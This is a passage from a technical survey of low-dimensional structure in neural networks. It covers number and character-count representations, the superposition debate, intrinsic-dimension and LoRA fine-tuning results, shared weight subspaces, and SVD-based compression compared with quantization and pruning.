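| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the complete activation, and removing its directions did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. But for division, multiplication and the equation, the nine directions of greatest variance did better than the helix, so the representation of numbers probably has further structure that addition doesn't need. Researchers who report a dimension count for numbers therefore need to name the task.

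The helix is much smaller than the computation that uses it. In GPT-J, 17 of the 448 attention heads accounted for 80% of the attention layers' effect on the answer. About five layers then combine the numbers, and another nine turn the result into an output.

### Counting characters

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described another curve in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives words and word fragments instead of letters. As the count grows, the activations move along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace.

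A model could also represent the count along a straight axis, but some operations would be harder. A neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. Along a straight line, any weighted sum is largest at one end, so it can't single out a count of 40. If the counts lie on a circle instead, a weighted sum can peak at 40 and fall off on both sides. The count is a single variable, but it takes up several flat dimensions, like the rolled-up sheet of paper.

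### Predicting whether an answer is correct

The directions that encode grammatical number are easy to count because one is much stronger than the rest. Other properties have no obvious cut-off between strong and weak directions. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a language model's answer was correct, using only the model's last-layer activation at the end of the answer. They did this to select reliable answers from a weak model, the teacher, and train a stronger model on them.

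The predictor gave a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one 92% of the time for general-knowledge questions and 83–84% of the time for mathematics. It still worked on new question sets in the same format but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess puzzles. This suggests that the models do not represent correctness along a single axis shared by all tasks. When a prediction is imperfect and can improve gradually, the number of dimensions it needs depends on the accuracy required, just as the count for the matrix W depended on the threshold.

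### Superposition

Each of these results came from a question that researchers chose about a single behaviour. A language model has a vast number of behaviours and uses the same layers for all of them. If each behaviour needed its own 16 dimensions, at right angles to those of every other behaviour, a layer with 4,096 dimensions would have room for only 256 behaviours.

The superposition hypothesis is that a layer with n dimensions can represent many more than n features by storing them along directions that are only nearly at right angles. In a small example, three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer measures the activation along that feature's direction. When only the first feature is active, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which makes the result exact. If the first two features are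 active together, they interfere, and the reading for each drops to 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. Large layers have much more room, since two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that superposition definitely occurs in at least some situations, since researchers have built small artificial networks that store features this way. The evidence for language models is less direct. Superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Superposition also motivated sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists superposition as a hypothesis.

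The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. If a layer with two neurons stores one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that polysemantic units arise in networks with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that a neuron may also seem to respond to several concepts only because the same word expresses them all, as "bank" does for the side of a river and a place that keeps money.

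### The case that neurons are already readable

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its main evidence. Cammarata had helped find the best-known example in 2019, in the image classifier InceptionV1. A feature for cars seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, and nobody seems to have published a second circuit of the same kind.

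Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, rather than more neurons shared by unrelated concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger one had several for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated concepts to share them, the smaller networks should have had more of this sharing.

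For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures came from a neuron extending its original role. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on judgements about which jobs count as related and which activations are weak enough to ignore.

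Other work supports parts of this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to two things that look unrelated, a password-cracking tool and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" in both cases. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so one that packed two unrelated concepts together would tend to add both at once. Shone and Dunlap saw this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

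*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested neurons on a larger scale. It used a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant role, though some were polysemantic, meaning they had several unrelated roles.

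In a November 2026 reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai questioned what this sparsity shows by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models without experts. In the companion paper's model, one expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it intact. When inneratom-ai included it and ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them, not 7.8%. These counts do not test Cammarata's figure of 90%.

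*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes a position between the two. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The residual stream also needs more compression. In Schiffman's small networks for modular addition, for example, 1,024 neurons wrote to a residual stream of 128 dimensions, so their output directions could not all be at right angles. If Linsefors is right, most of Cammarata's evidence about neurons could be correct without showing how the residual stream stores features. Schiffman found the agreement axis in the residual stream, and the number helix is there too.

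### Describing a whole model

If superposition is widespread, describing each behaviour with a small subspace does not give a small description of the whole model. There are more features than dimensions, and identifying them requires a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, which only approximates the first. The subspaces also overlap. Removing 3% of a layer's dimensions removes about 3% of the squared length of a feature that points in a random direction, so switching off one behaviour slightly disturbs many others.

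If Cammarata is right, researchers can describe the network itself, neuron by neuron, and they know the number of parts from the start. The description is still long, because the largest Gemma 3 model uses hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token, and it is inexact. Tigges and colleagues had a model simulate neurons from short written descriptions, and the simulations repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neurons, relative to the most such a repair could achieve. Descriptions of this quality could help someone find a fault, but a proof would need to account for what they miss.

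Neither view makes the stored model much smaller. The neurons that matter change from token to token, so deleting the weakest ones for one sentence would remove some that matter for the next. This sparsity could save computation if the hardware can skip inactive neurons, but the model still has to keep nearly all its weights.

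## Fine-tuning a large model through a few adjustable numbers

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a particular task by training it further. Because the weights are already useful, fine-tuning may need to change them in only a few directions, even if the model itself uses many. Researchers have tested this by limiting how many numbers training can adjust.

### Training along random directions

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the basic method. They fix the starting weights θ₀ of a network and pick d random directions in the space of all its weights. Training then adjusts only d coordinates, z:

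θ = θ₀ + Pz

The columns of the matrix P are the random directions, and z starts at zero. Every weight can still change, but the overall change must be a linear combination of these directions.

"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" first considers a problem with 1,000 parameters. The first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10, which gives ten equations. Searching along ten random directions provides ten unknowns, enough to solve the equations, while nine would almost certainly be too few. The problem's intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, and a solution can move in 990 independent directions and still satisfy the equations.

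Nobody can count the equations for a real network, so Li and colleagues retrained it with larger and larger d until it reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training. They didn't require 100% because tiny differences in accuracy would then change the answer a lot. A network with 199,210 parameters that classifies handwritten digits needed about 750 coordinates, or 0.4% of its parameter count. A convolutional network with 44,426 parameters needed 290. When they varied the depth and width of the first kind of network, the number of parameters changed 24-fold but the intrinsic dimension changed little. The extra parameters mostly added ways to express the same solution.

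A computer can regenerate θ₀ and P from two random seeds, so it only has to store the seeds and the 750 coordinates. This reduces the file from 793 to 3.2 kilobytes. The rebuilt network still has all 199,210 weights and runs no faster, and its accuracy is poor for digit recognition. Li and colleagues also trained 1,000 small networks in the ordinary way to see whether they could do as well. For most levels of accuracy, the fully connected networks needed more parameters than the random-direction method needed coordinates. The gap was smaller for convolutional networks.

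### Pretrained language models

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to language models, using the pretrained weights as θ₀. Storing 1,000 random directions for RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million parameters, would take 1.42 terabytes. They therefore used a structured random transformation that a computer can apply without storing the directions, and in one version they also let training rescale each layer. That version gave these intrinsic dimensions for two tasks:

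| Model | Do two sentences mean the same? | Do two questions mean the same? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The 90% threshold is lenient for yes-or-no tasks like these. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the threshold is 76.5%. Guessing gets 50% right when both answers are equally common, so a model can pass with about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

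Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily, although pretraining did not use the tasks' data. The architecture and tasks stayed the same, so this is good evidence that pretraining itself reduces the number of coordinates that fine-tuning needs. Larger models also tended to need fewer coordinates, but that comparison used existing models that differed in more than size.

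The 207 numbers describe the task only in relation to RoBERTa-Large. Without that model's weights, they are useless.

### Fractions and absolute counts

In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) tested both pretrained and randomly initialized networks. They counted a run as successful if its training loss came within 0.05 of the loss from ordinary training, and looked for the number of coordinates at which half the runs succeeded. Most of the ranges below come from two or more kinds of random direction.

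| Network and task | Starting weights | Parameters | Coordinates needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small perceptron, digits | Random | 6,634 | 939–1,195 | 14–18% |
| Small convolutional network, photographs | Random | 19,466 | 3,072–6,144 | 16–32% |
| Vision transformer, photographs | Random | 1.8 million | About 380–600 | 0.02–0.03% |
| ResNet-18, photographs | Random | 11.2 million | About 6,000 | 0.05% |
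| bert-tiny, film reviews | Pretrained | 413,314 | 1,792–2,560 | 0.43–0.62% |

The count for bert-tiny excludes its word embeddings, which stayed frozen. The contrast between 14–32% for the two smallest networks and under 1% for bert-tiny suggests a large benefit from pretraining, but Cheng and colleagues caution that this is not a controlled comparison, because the models, data and training budgets all differ. The two larger networks also started from random weights, yet they needed an even smaller share than bert-tiny, and bert-tiny needed more coordinates in total than the perceptron. These percentages depend heavily on how many parameters each network has, so Aghajanyan and colleagues' measurements taken during pretraining are better evidence of pretraining's effect.

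The low counts for the larger networks also depend on a weak baseline from ordinary training. Ordinary training of the vision transformer reached only 36% accuracy on photographs in ten classes. When Cheng and colleagues improved the ordinary training of ResNet-18, none of the numbers of coordinates they had originally tried was enough to match its loss. In a separate comparison with matched training, ResNet-18 trained through a million coordinates, equal to 9.4% of its parameter count, did about as well on test images as the ordinary network (90.3% against 90.0%). For the small convolutional network, switching optimizers raised the number of coordinates required by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

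### Low-rank adapters

Random directions are a harsh restriction, because training has no say in them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the leading method for fine-tuning with few parameters, lets training choose the directions but limits how many it can use in each weight matrix. It replaces a frozen matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

where α is a constant and r is the chosen rank. If W has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

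If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank is 16, A and B together contain 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers. Full fine-tuning would adjust all 16.8 million entries of W, 128 times as many. The adapted matrix W′ is still as large as W.

Training fewer numbers also takes less memory, because an optimizer normally stores a gradient and running averages for each one. According to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually requires about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA requires only slightly more than running it.

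Thinking Machines compared LoRA adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On small and medium-sized datasets for instruction following and reasoning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning if its rank was high enough. When a dataset exceeded an adapter's capacity, learning slowed, and this happened sooner at lower ranks. Using a large batch of examples in each training step also hurt LoRA's performance more than that of full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.

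The position of the adapters mattered as well as their size. Rank-256 adapters in the attention layers alone did worse than rank-128 adapters in the perceptron layers alone, although both had about 250 million parameters. Low-rank adapters can still have many parameters. Rank-256 adapters in every layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model have 700 million.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can perform equally well but learn different weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices whose singular value decompositions have very different structures. LoRA's success therefore shows that a low-rank change is enough for many tasks, but it does not show that full fine-tuning would have found the same change.

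### Reinforcement learning with 13 parameters

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics, a program can assign the reward by checking the final answer. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning on mathematics.

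Their explanation is that reinforcement learning provides little information. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt yields one bit (right or wrong), training provides at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the Llama model has three million parameters, which is ample capacity for that much information.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It builds the change to each weight matrix as follows:

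1. Take the SVD of the frozen matrix and keep its two strongest directions on the input side and on the output side.
2. Connect them through a 2 by 2 matrix, which controls how the change mixes these directions.
3. Write that small matrix as a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, and train only the weights in the sum.
4. Use the same weights for many matrices throughout the model.

*How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports that rank-1 LoRA trains about 2.5 million numbers for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains the small connecting matrix directly, which takes at least one number for each of 196 weight matrices. TinyLoRA shares numbers across matrices, so it can train as few as one.

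Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train this model on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematical word problems. Its test accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training must also store irrelevant details of the example solutions, such as their wording, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. The model did not write the example solutions itself, which may also explain some of the difference.

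The rise from 76% to 91% probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned. In the paper's other main experiment, which used a different training and testing setup, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K with no training and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from the model adapting to the test's format. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

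The second experiment also included harder problems. The average score over six tests was 40.3% without training, 50.1% after training 13 numbers, 53.2% after training 196 and 55.2% after full training. Training 13 numbers thus gave about two thirds of the improvement from full training. For a related model with 3 billion parameters, training 16 numbers gave less than a third.

These results may not carry over to other subjects or models. All the tasks were mathematical. Llama models typically needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. Training fewer than five numbers barely helped the Llama models.

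### A shared subspace for many models

If fine-tuning for one task requires only a few directions in weight space, different tasks may share those directions. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes that, in networks with the same architecture, each layer's weights tend to end up in the same low-dimensional subspace, largely regardless of the networks' training data and starting weights.

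One method for finding directions shared across models stacks the weights of corresponding layers from many models with the same architecture. It then subtracts an average, applies an SVD and keeps the strongest directions. Each model then needs only its own coefficients along these directions.

In one layer, 500 adapters of rank 16 that each contribute 16 vectors of length 4,096 would contain 32.8 million numbers. If 100 shared directions describe these vectors well, the directions take 409,600 numbers and the coefficients 800,000, which together is 27 times fewer. For 500 real adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, Kaushik and colleagues report a 19-fold saving.

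They also tested whether the shared directions work for adapters that were not used to choose them. On nine tasks with such adapters, the original adapters scored 73.7 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. Rebuilt adapters scored 55.8 when the directions came from 50 other adapters, 71.9 with 250 and 72.3 with 450. The shared directions can therefore represent new adapters quite well, but only if they come from a large collection.

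Another test used about 500 vision transformers that other people had trained and published. Models from this collection, rebuilt from 16 shared directions per layer, were 94.1% accurate, against 94.4% for the originals. For five models from outside the collection, rebuilding lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 87.8%, which is 40% more errors. Kaushik and colleagues also trained models for new tasks by adjusting only about 10,000 coefficients instead of 86 million weights. Accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.1% on pictures of food, but from 98.8% to 90.1% on pictures of flowers.

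### How far the universality extends

Most of this evidence comes from groups of models that started from the same pretrained model. The Mistral adapters all modify one base model, the 50 Llama models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, and the names of many of the vision transformers indicate that they are versions of one pretrained model. Such models would resemble one another even if independently trained networks did not. The method also leaves out the first and last layers, which may differ in size between tasks. Each rebuilt image classifier can therefore apply its own last layer to features that it shares with the others because of pretraining.

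The paper's theorem assumes that tasks have a dominant shared subspace and that each model has learned its task accurately enough. Under these assumptions, adding more models gives a better estimate of that subspace. The theorem does not show that a small shared subspace exists, and the revised paper describes the analysis as "conditional motivation, not as a proof of universality".

Experiments on networks trained from scratch are fewer and harder to interpret. In the main one, Kaushik and colleagues used nine ResNet-50 image classifiers and rebuilt each tested network from directions found in the other eight, keeping 80% of the variance. The rebuilt networks averaged 77.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the originals. But these directions describe only the networks' small convolutional filters. A 3 by 3 filter has nine numbers, so its subspace can have at most nine dimensions, and the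 filters of many image networks contain similar patterns, such as edges. How a network combines its thousands of filters depends on coefficients that are not shared between networks.

A test on 20 networks that generate three-dimensional shapes is more relevant, because it used whole weight matrices and every network started from random weights. Keeping only enough directions to capture 95% of the variance raised the average distance between generated and true shapes from 0.051 to 0.087, and results varied widely between shapes. That may still be many directions, so this result alone does not establish a small subspace.

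An adapter's change BA can come from many pairs of matrices, because doubling B and halving A leaves the product unchanged, as do many more complicated adjustments. Kaushik and colleagues analysed A and B separately, and acknowledge that their result describes the stored matrices and may not hold for the change itself.

Other work suggests that independently trained transformers do not share directions. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine 70-million-parameter language models that differed in their random seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model's activations reconstructed another model's activations less accurately than guessing their average would. After McCann fitted a rotation between the two sets of activations, the autoencoder worked almost as well on the second model as on the first. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random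 ones.

This agrees with Schiffman's small networks, whose subspaces held the same contents but lay nearly at right angles. McCann measured activations, but the weights that read and write those activations must be rotated to match. A shared list of weight directions would therefore fail for such models unless someone aligned the models first. Fine-tuned models avoid this because they inherit their coordinates from the base model. The evidence so far is much stronger for a subspace shared within a family of related models than for one shared by every model with the same architecture. McCann has not tested models with more than 10 billion parameters, so larger ones could behave differently.

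### A small change is not a small model

The storage saved by these methods depends on how many versions of a model someone wants to keep. At two bytes per number, Qwen2.5-7B takes 15.2 gigabytes. Storing versions for 500 tasks would require approximately the following:

| Method | Base model | All 500 changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | – | – | 7,600 GB |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 15.2 GB | 81 GB | 96 GB |
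| LoRA, rank 32, if a shared subspace saves 19-fold | 15.2 GB | 4.3 GB | 19.5 GB |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 15.2 GB | 2.5 GB | 17.7 GB |
| TinyLoRA, 13 numbers | 15.2 GB | 13 kB | 15.2 GB |

The largest saving comes from storing the base model once. Shrinking the adapters makes it easier to send them between machines or keep many in memory, but the total cannot fall below 15.2 gigabytes unless the base model is compressed. For a single task, even a change stored in 26 bytes saves nothing when the model runs, because every answer still requires the full set of weights. A formal proof about the fine-tuned model would also have to cover all its layers.

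Training fewer numbers gives tighter statistical bounds, because only the trained numbers count towards the description length if the base model is fixed in advance. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA for this reason. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits. With 7,500 training problems and 95% confidence, the description-length bound guarantees that the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by at most about 0.10. For a rank-1 adapter with 2.5 million numbers, this limit is about 43, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

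The bound would no longer apply if Qwen's pretraining data included some of those 7,500 problems, because the base model would then depend on them.

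## Shrinking whole models for deployment

Small adapters leave the base model at full size, so shrinking a language model for deployment requires compressing the base model's weights. Replacing each weight matrix with its best low-rank approximation is the most direct way to use low-dimensional structure, but it fails badly on language models.

### Why plain SVD fails

The usual measure of the damage from compression is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) reports a perplexity of 5.24 for Mistral-7B, while guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000. *Complete-SVD* (2026) reports perplexities between 19,438 and 44,495 for language models compressed with plain SVD, so these models had lost nearly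 everything they had learned.

The singular values of the weight matrices fall off too slowly for low-rank factorization to compress them well. Reducing a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix to a quarter of its size requires a rank of 512, which keeps only one direction in eight. *TwinQuant* (2026) reports that many of the other directions still carry substantial energy. Yu and Wu say that activations are low-rank but weights are not.

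A weight matrix defines an output for every possible input, including inputs that never occur. Plain SVD gives an error the same weight whether it affects an input direction that never occurs or one that occurs in every sentence.

### Minimizing the error in the outputs

The remedy is to choose the low-rank matrix that best reproduces the layer's outputs on real activations. Run the model on some sample text, called calibration data, and stack the activations that enter a layer as the columns of a matrix X. The layer's outputs are then Y = WX. The task is to find the matrix W′ of rank r that minimizes the sum of the squared entries of WX − W′X. The solution takes three steps:

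1. Whatever W′ is, W′X has rank at most r. The error therefore can't be smaller than that of the best rank-r approximation of Y, which is the sum of the squares of Y's dropped singular values.
2. Let the columns of U be the r directions in which the outputs are largest, which are the strongest eigenvectors of YYᵀ. Projecting the outputs onto these directions gives the best approximation, UUᵀY.
3. Since Y = WX, this projection equals (UUᵀW)X. The matrix W′ = UUᵀW therefore reaches the minimum.

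An engineer stores U and UᵀW as two thin matrices. *Swift-SVD* (2026) uses this solution and needs only one eigendecomposition per layer.

The earlier matrix W, with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), stretches (1, 1) ninefold and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. If the activations have a typical size of 10 along (1, −1) and 0.1 along (1, 1), and the two components are uncorrelated, then the outputs have a typical size of 10 along (1, −1) and 0.9 along (1, 1). Plain SVD keeps the direction that W stretches most, (1, 1), and loses 99.2% of the outputs' squared size. The output-based method keeps (1, −1), giving a matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and loses only 0.8%. However, this matrix approximates W with a squared error of 81, compared with 1 for plain SVD.

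The accuracy of the new matrix is limited by the quality of the calibration data. On the input (1, 1), W returns (9, 9), but the new matrix returns (0, 0).

Newer methods also consider how strongly the model's loss responds to each output, so they combine the same two ingredients as Schiffman's Algorithmic Core Extraction. *Complete-SVD* reports that using both works substantially better than using either alone. With 60% of the parameters left, the models in *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* had these perplexities:

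| Method | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.24 | 6.78 |
| ASVD (rescales the weights by average activation size) | 18,261 | 3,827 |
| SVD-LLM (minimizes output error) | 87.2 | 18.58 |
| AIR (also uses the response of the loss) | 60 | 16.65 |

Minimizing output error works much better, but both models are still much worse than the originals. Part of the difficulty may come from language. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) shows that attention matrices are hard to compress when the inputs spread over many directions, as text and images do, while measurements over time occupy few directions. Its compressed version of Chronos, a forecasting model, used 81.4% less memory and 65.4% less time with no loss of accuracy.

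### How much of their rank image classifiers use

Garg, Koguchi and colleagues at Apple applied a similar idea to image classifiers in *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks* (2024). They projected each weight matrix onto the subspaces its inputs and outputs occupy. They searched for the smallest subspaces that reduced accuracy by at most 0.1% per projection, which amounts to a sufficiency test on every layer. A layer's utilized rank is the rank of its projected matrix, and the mean layer utilization is that rank divided by the largest possible rank, averaged over layers.

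| Network | Utilization | Parameters left | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 35% | 48% | 80.9% | 80.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 20% | 25% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| DeiT-Base | 49% | 64% | 82.0% | 81.5% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 86% | 99% | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| Swin-Large | 53% | 74% | 86.3% | 85.3% |

The weight matrices of the two ViT networks had looked almost full-rank, with average ranks of 94% and 81% of the maximum. The small accuracy losses depend on fine-tuning after compression. In a network with 50 layers, the permitted accuracy drops could add up to 10 percentage points before fine-tuning. The original ViT networks did not get the same extra training, so the comparison slightly favours the compressed versions.

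Utilization can be low partly because a network is too large for its task. DeiT-Tiny, a much smaller vision transformer, was almost fully utilized. Utilization also rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when Garg and colleagues trained the same kinds of network to distinguish 100 classes of small photographs instead of 10.

Broad pretraining had a similar effect. A vision transformer with frozen pretrained weights and a new last layer had a utilization of 69%, compared with 35% for one trained only on ImageNet. Garg and colleagues call this pretraining self-supervised in their abstract, but they used SWAG, which is weakly supervised. A network that has learned features for many tasks has less unused rank, which suggests that general-purpose language models will be harder to compress than these classifiers.

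### Low rank, spare precision and unused parts

Quantization and pruning are alternatives to factorization that do not rely on low-dimensional structure. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which works when the weights are more precise than they need to be. Pruning sets weights to zero or deletes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, which works when those parts contribute little. Distillation, a fourth approach, trains a smaller model to imitate the original.

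von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compared quantization, pruning and distillation on Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns show accuracy as a percentage of the original model's accuracy.

| Method | File size | Tokens per second | Knowledge kept | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 15.0 GB | 41,498 | 100% | 100% |
| 4-bit quantization (AWQ) | 5.4 GB | 38,150 | 99.8% | 87.4% |
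| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ) | 5.4 GB | 41,562 | 99.9% | 81.2% |
| 8-bit quantization (SmoothQuant) | 8.5 GB | 55,109 | 97.2% | 87.6% |
| Pruning half the weights (Wanda) | 15.0 GB | 42,337 | 83.7% | 40.2% |
| Pruning two weights in every four (Wanda) | 15.0 GB | 71,194 | 61.1% | 30.7% |
| Distillation (Minitron-Width) | 8.5 GB | 68,595 | 95.1% | 61.4% |

Pruning doesn't reduce the file size here because the software still stores the zeros. It speeds the model up only when the zeros follow a regular pattern that the chip can skip. Four-bit quantization cuts the delay before an answer from 955 milliseconds to between 661 and 730, but doesn't raise the number of tokens per second. It takes less than 20 minutes to apply, whereas the distilled model needed an estimated 120 hours on a large cluster.

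Factorization can speed up a model without special hardware, because the two thin matrices it produces are ordinary matrices. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) notes that many pruning and quantization methods give only limited speedups without specialized hardware and software. The speedup from factorization depends on keeping the two thin matrices separate when the model runs. According to *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026), most SVD-based methods do this, but BitStack has to rebuild the full weight matrices before computing with them.

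Factorization loses more accuracy than quantization. Removing 40% of Mistral's parameters by factorization raises its perplexity elevenfold, while 4-bit quantization removes about 64% of Llama's file and barely affects its knowledge scores. The models and tests differ, but the gap is large. Comparisons with structured pruning, which deletes whole components, are mixed. AIR beat two structured pruning methods at equal memory. In *LowRankArena* (2026), SVD methods matched structured pruning on multiple-choice questions but were worse at predicting text. Two SVD methods scored above chance on all seven question sets but had perplexities of 81 and 54, compared with 35 for the pruning method LLM-Pruner. None of these models were retrained after compression.

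A calculation with random weights helps explain why quantization does so well. A large square matrix of normally distributed 16-bit numbers can be compressed to a quarter of its size in two ways. Rounding each number to 4 bits, using the best 16 evenly spaced values, gives a squared error of about 1% of the total, while keeping only the largest eighth of the singular values gives about 62%. Trained matrices have more structure than random ones, and activation-aware low-rank methods use it, but they start with a much larger error than quantization.

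Low-rank factorization and quantization can be combined, although most of the saving then comes from quantization. In an example from *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, removing 10% of the parameters of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by SVD and then quantizing to 4 bits reduces the matrix to 23.2% of its original size. Quantization alone, with one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights, would reduce it to 25.8%. *Break Through the Compression Bottleneck* (2026) proves that the errors from the two methods interact and recommends factorizing before quantizing.

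The small files in which people now run language models are therefore mostly evidence of spare precision, not of low dimension.

### How many facts fit in a parameter

A file of B bits cannot hold more than B bits of independent facts, so a model full of such facts has a minimum size. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how many bits fit in each parameter. They trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another. The amount a model has memorized is the total information in the sequences minus the number of bits needed to encode them using the model.

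As the dataset grew, memorization levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so memorizing one sequence takes roughly 200 parameters. Training with 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised average memorization only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the bits in each weight therefore seem to store nothing about the data, which is consistent with the success of quantization.

The number of bits a network stores per parameter depends on the data and on training. Using made-up facts, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found a capacity of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which stayed the same after quantization to 8 bits. A test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 bits. Both figures are lower bounds on what a network could store, since training may not find the best weights.

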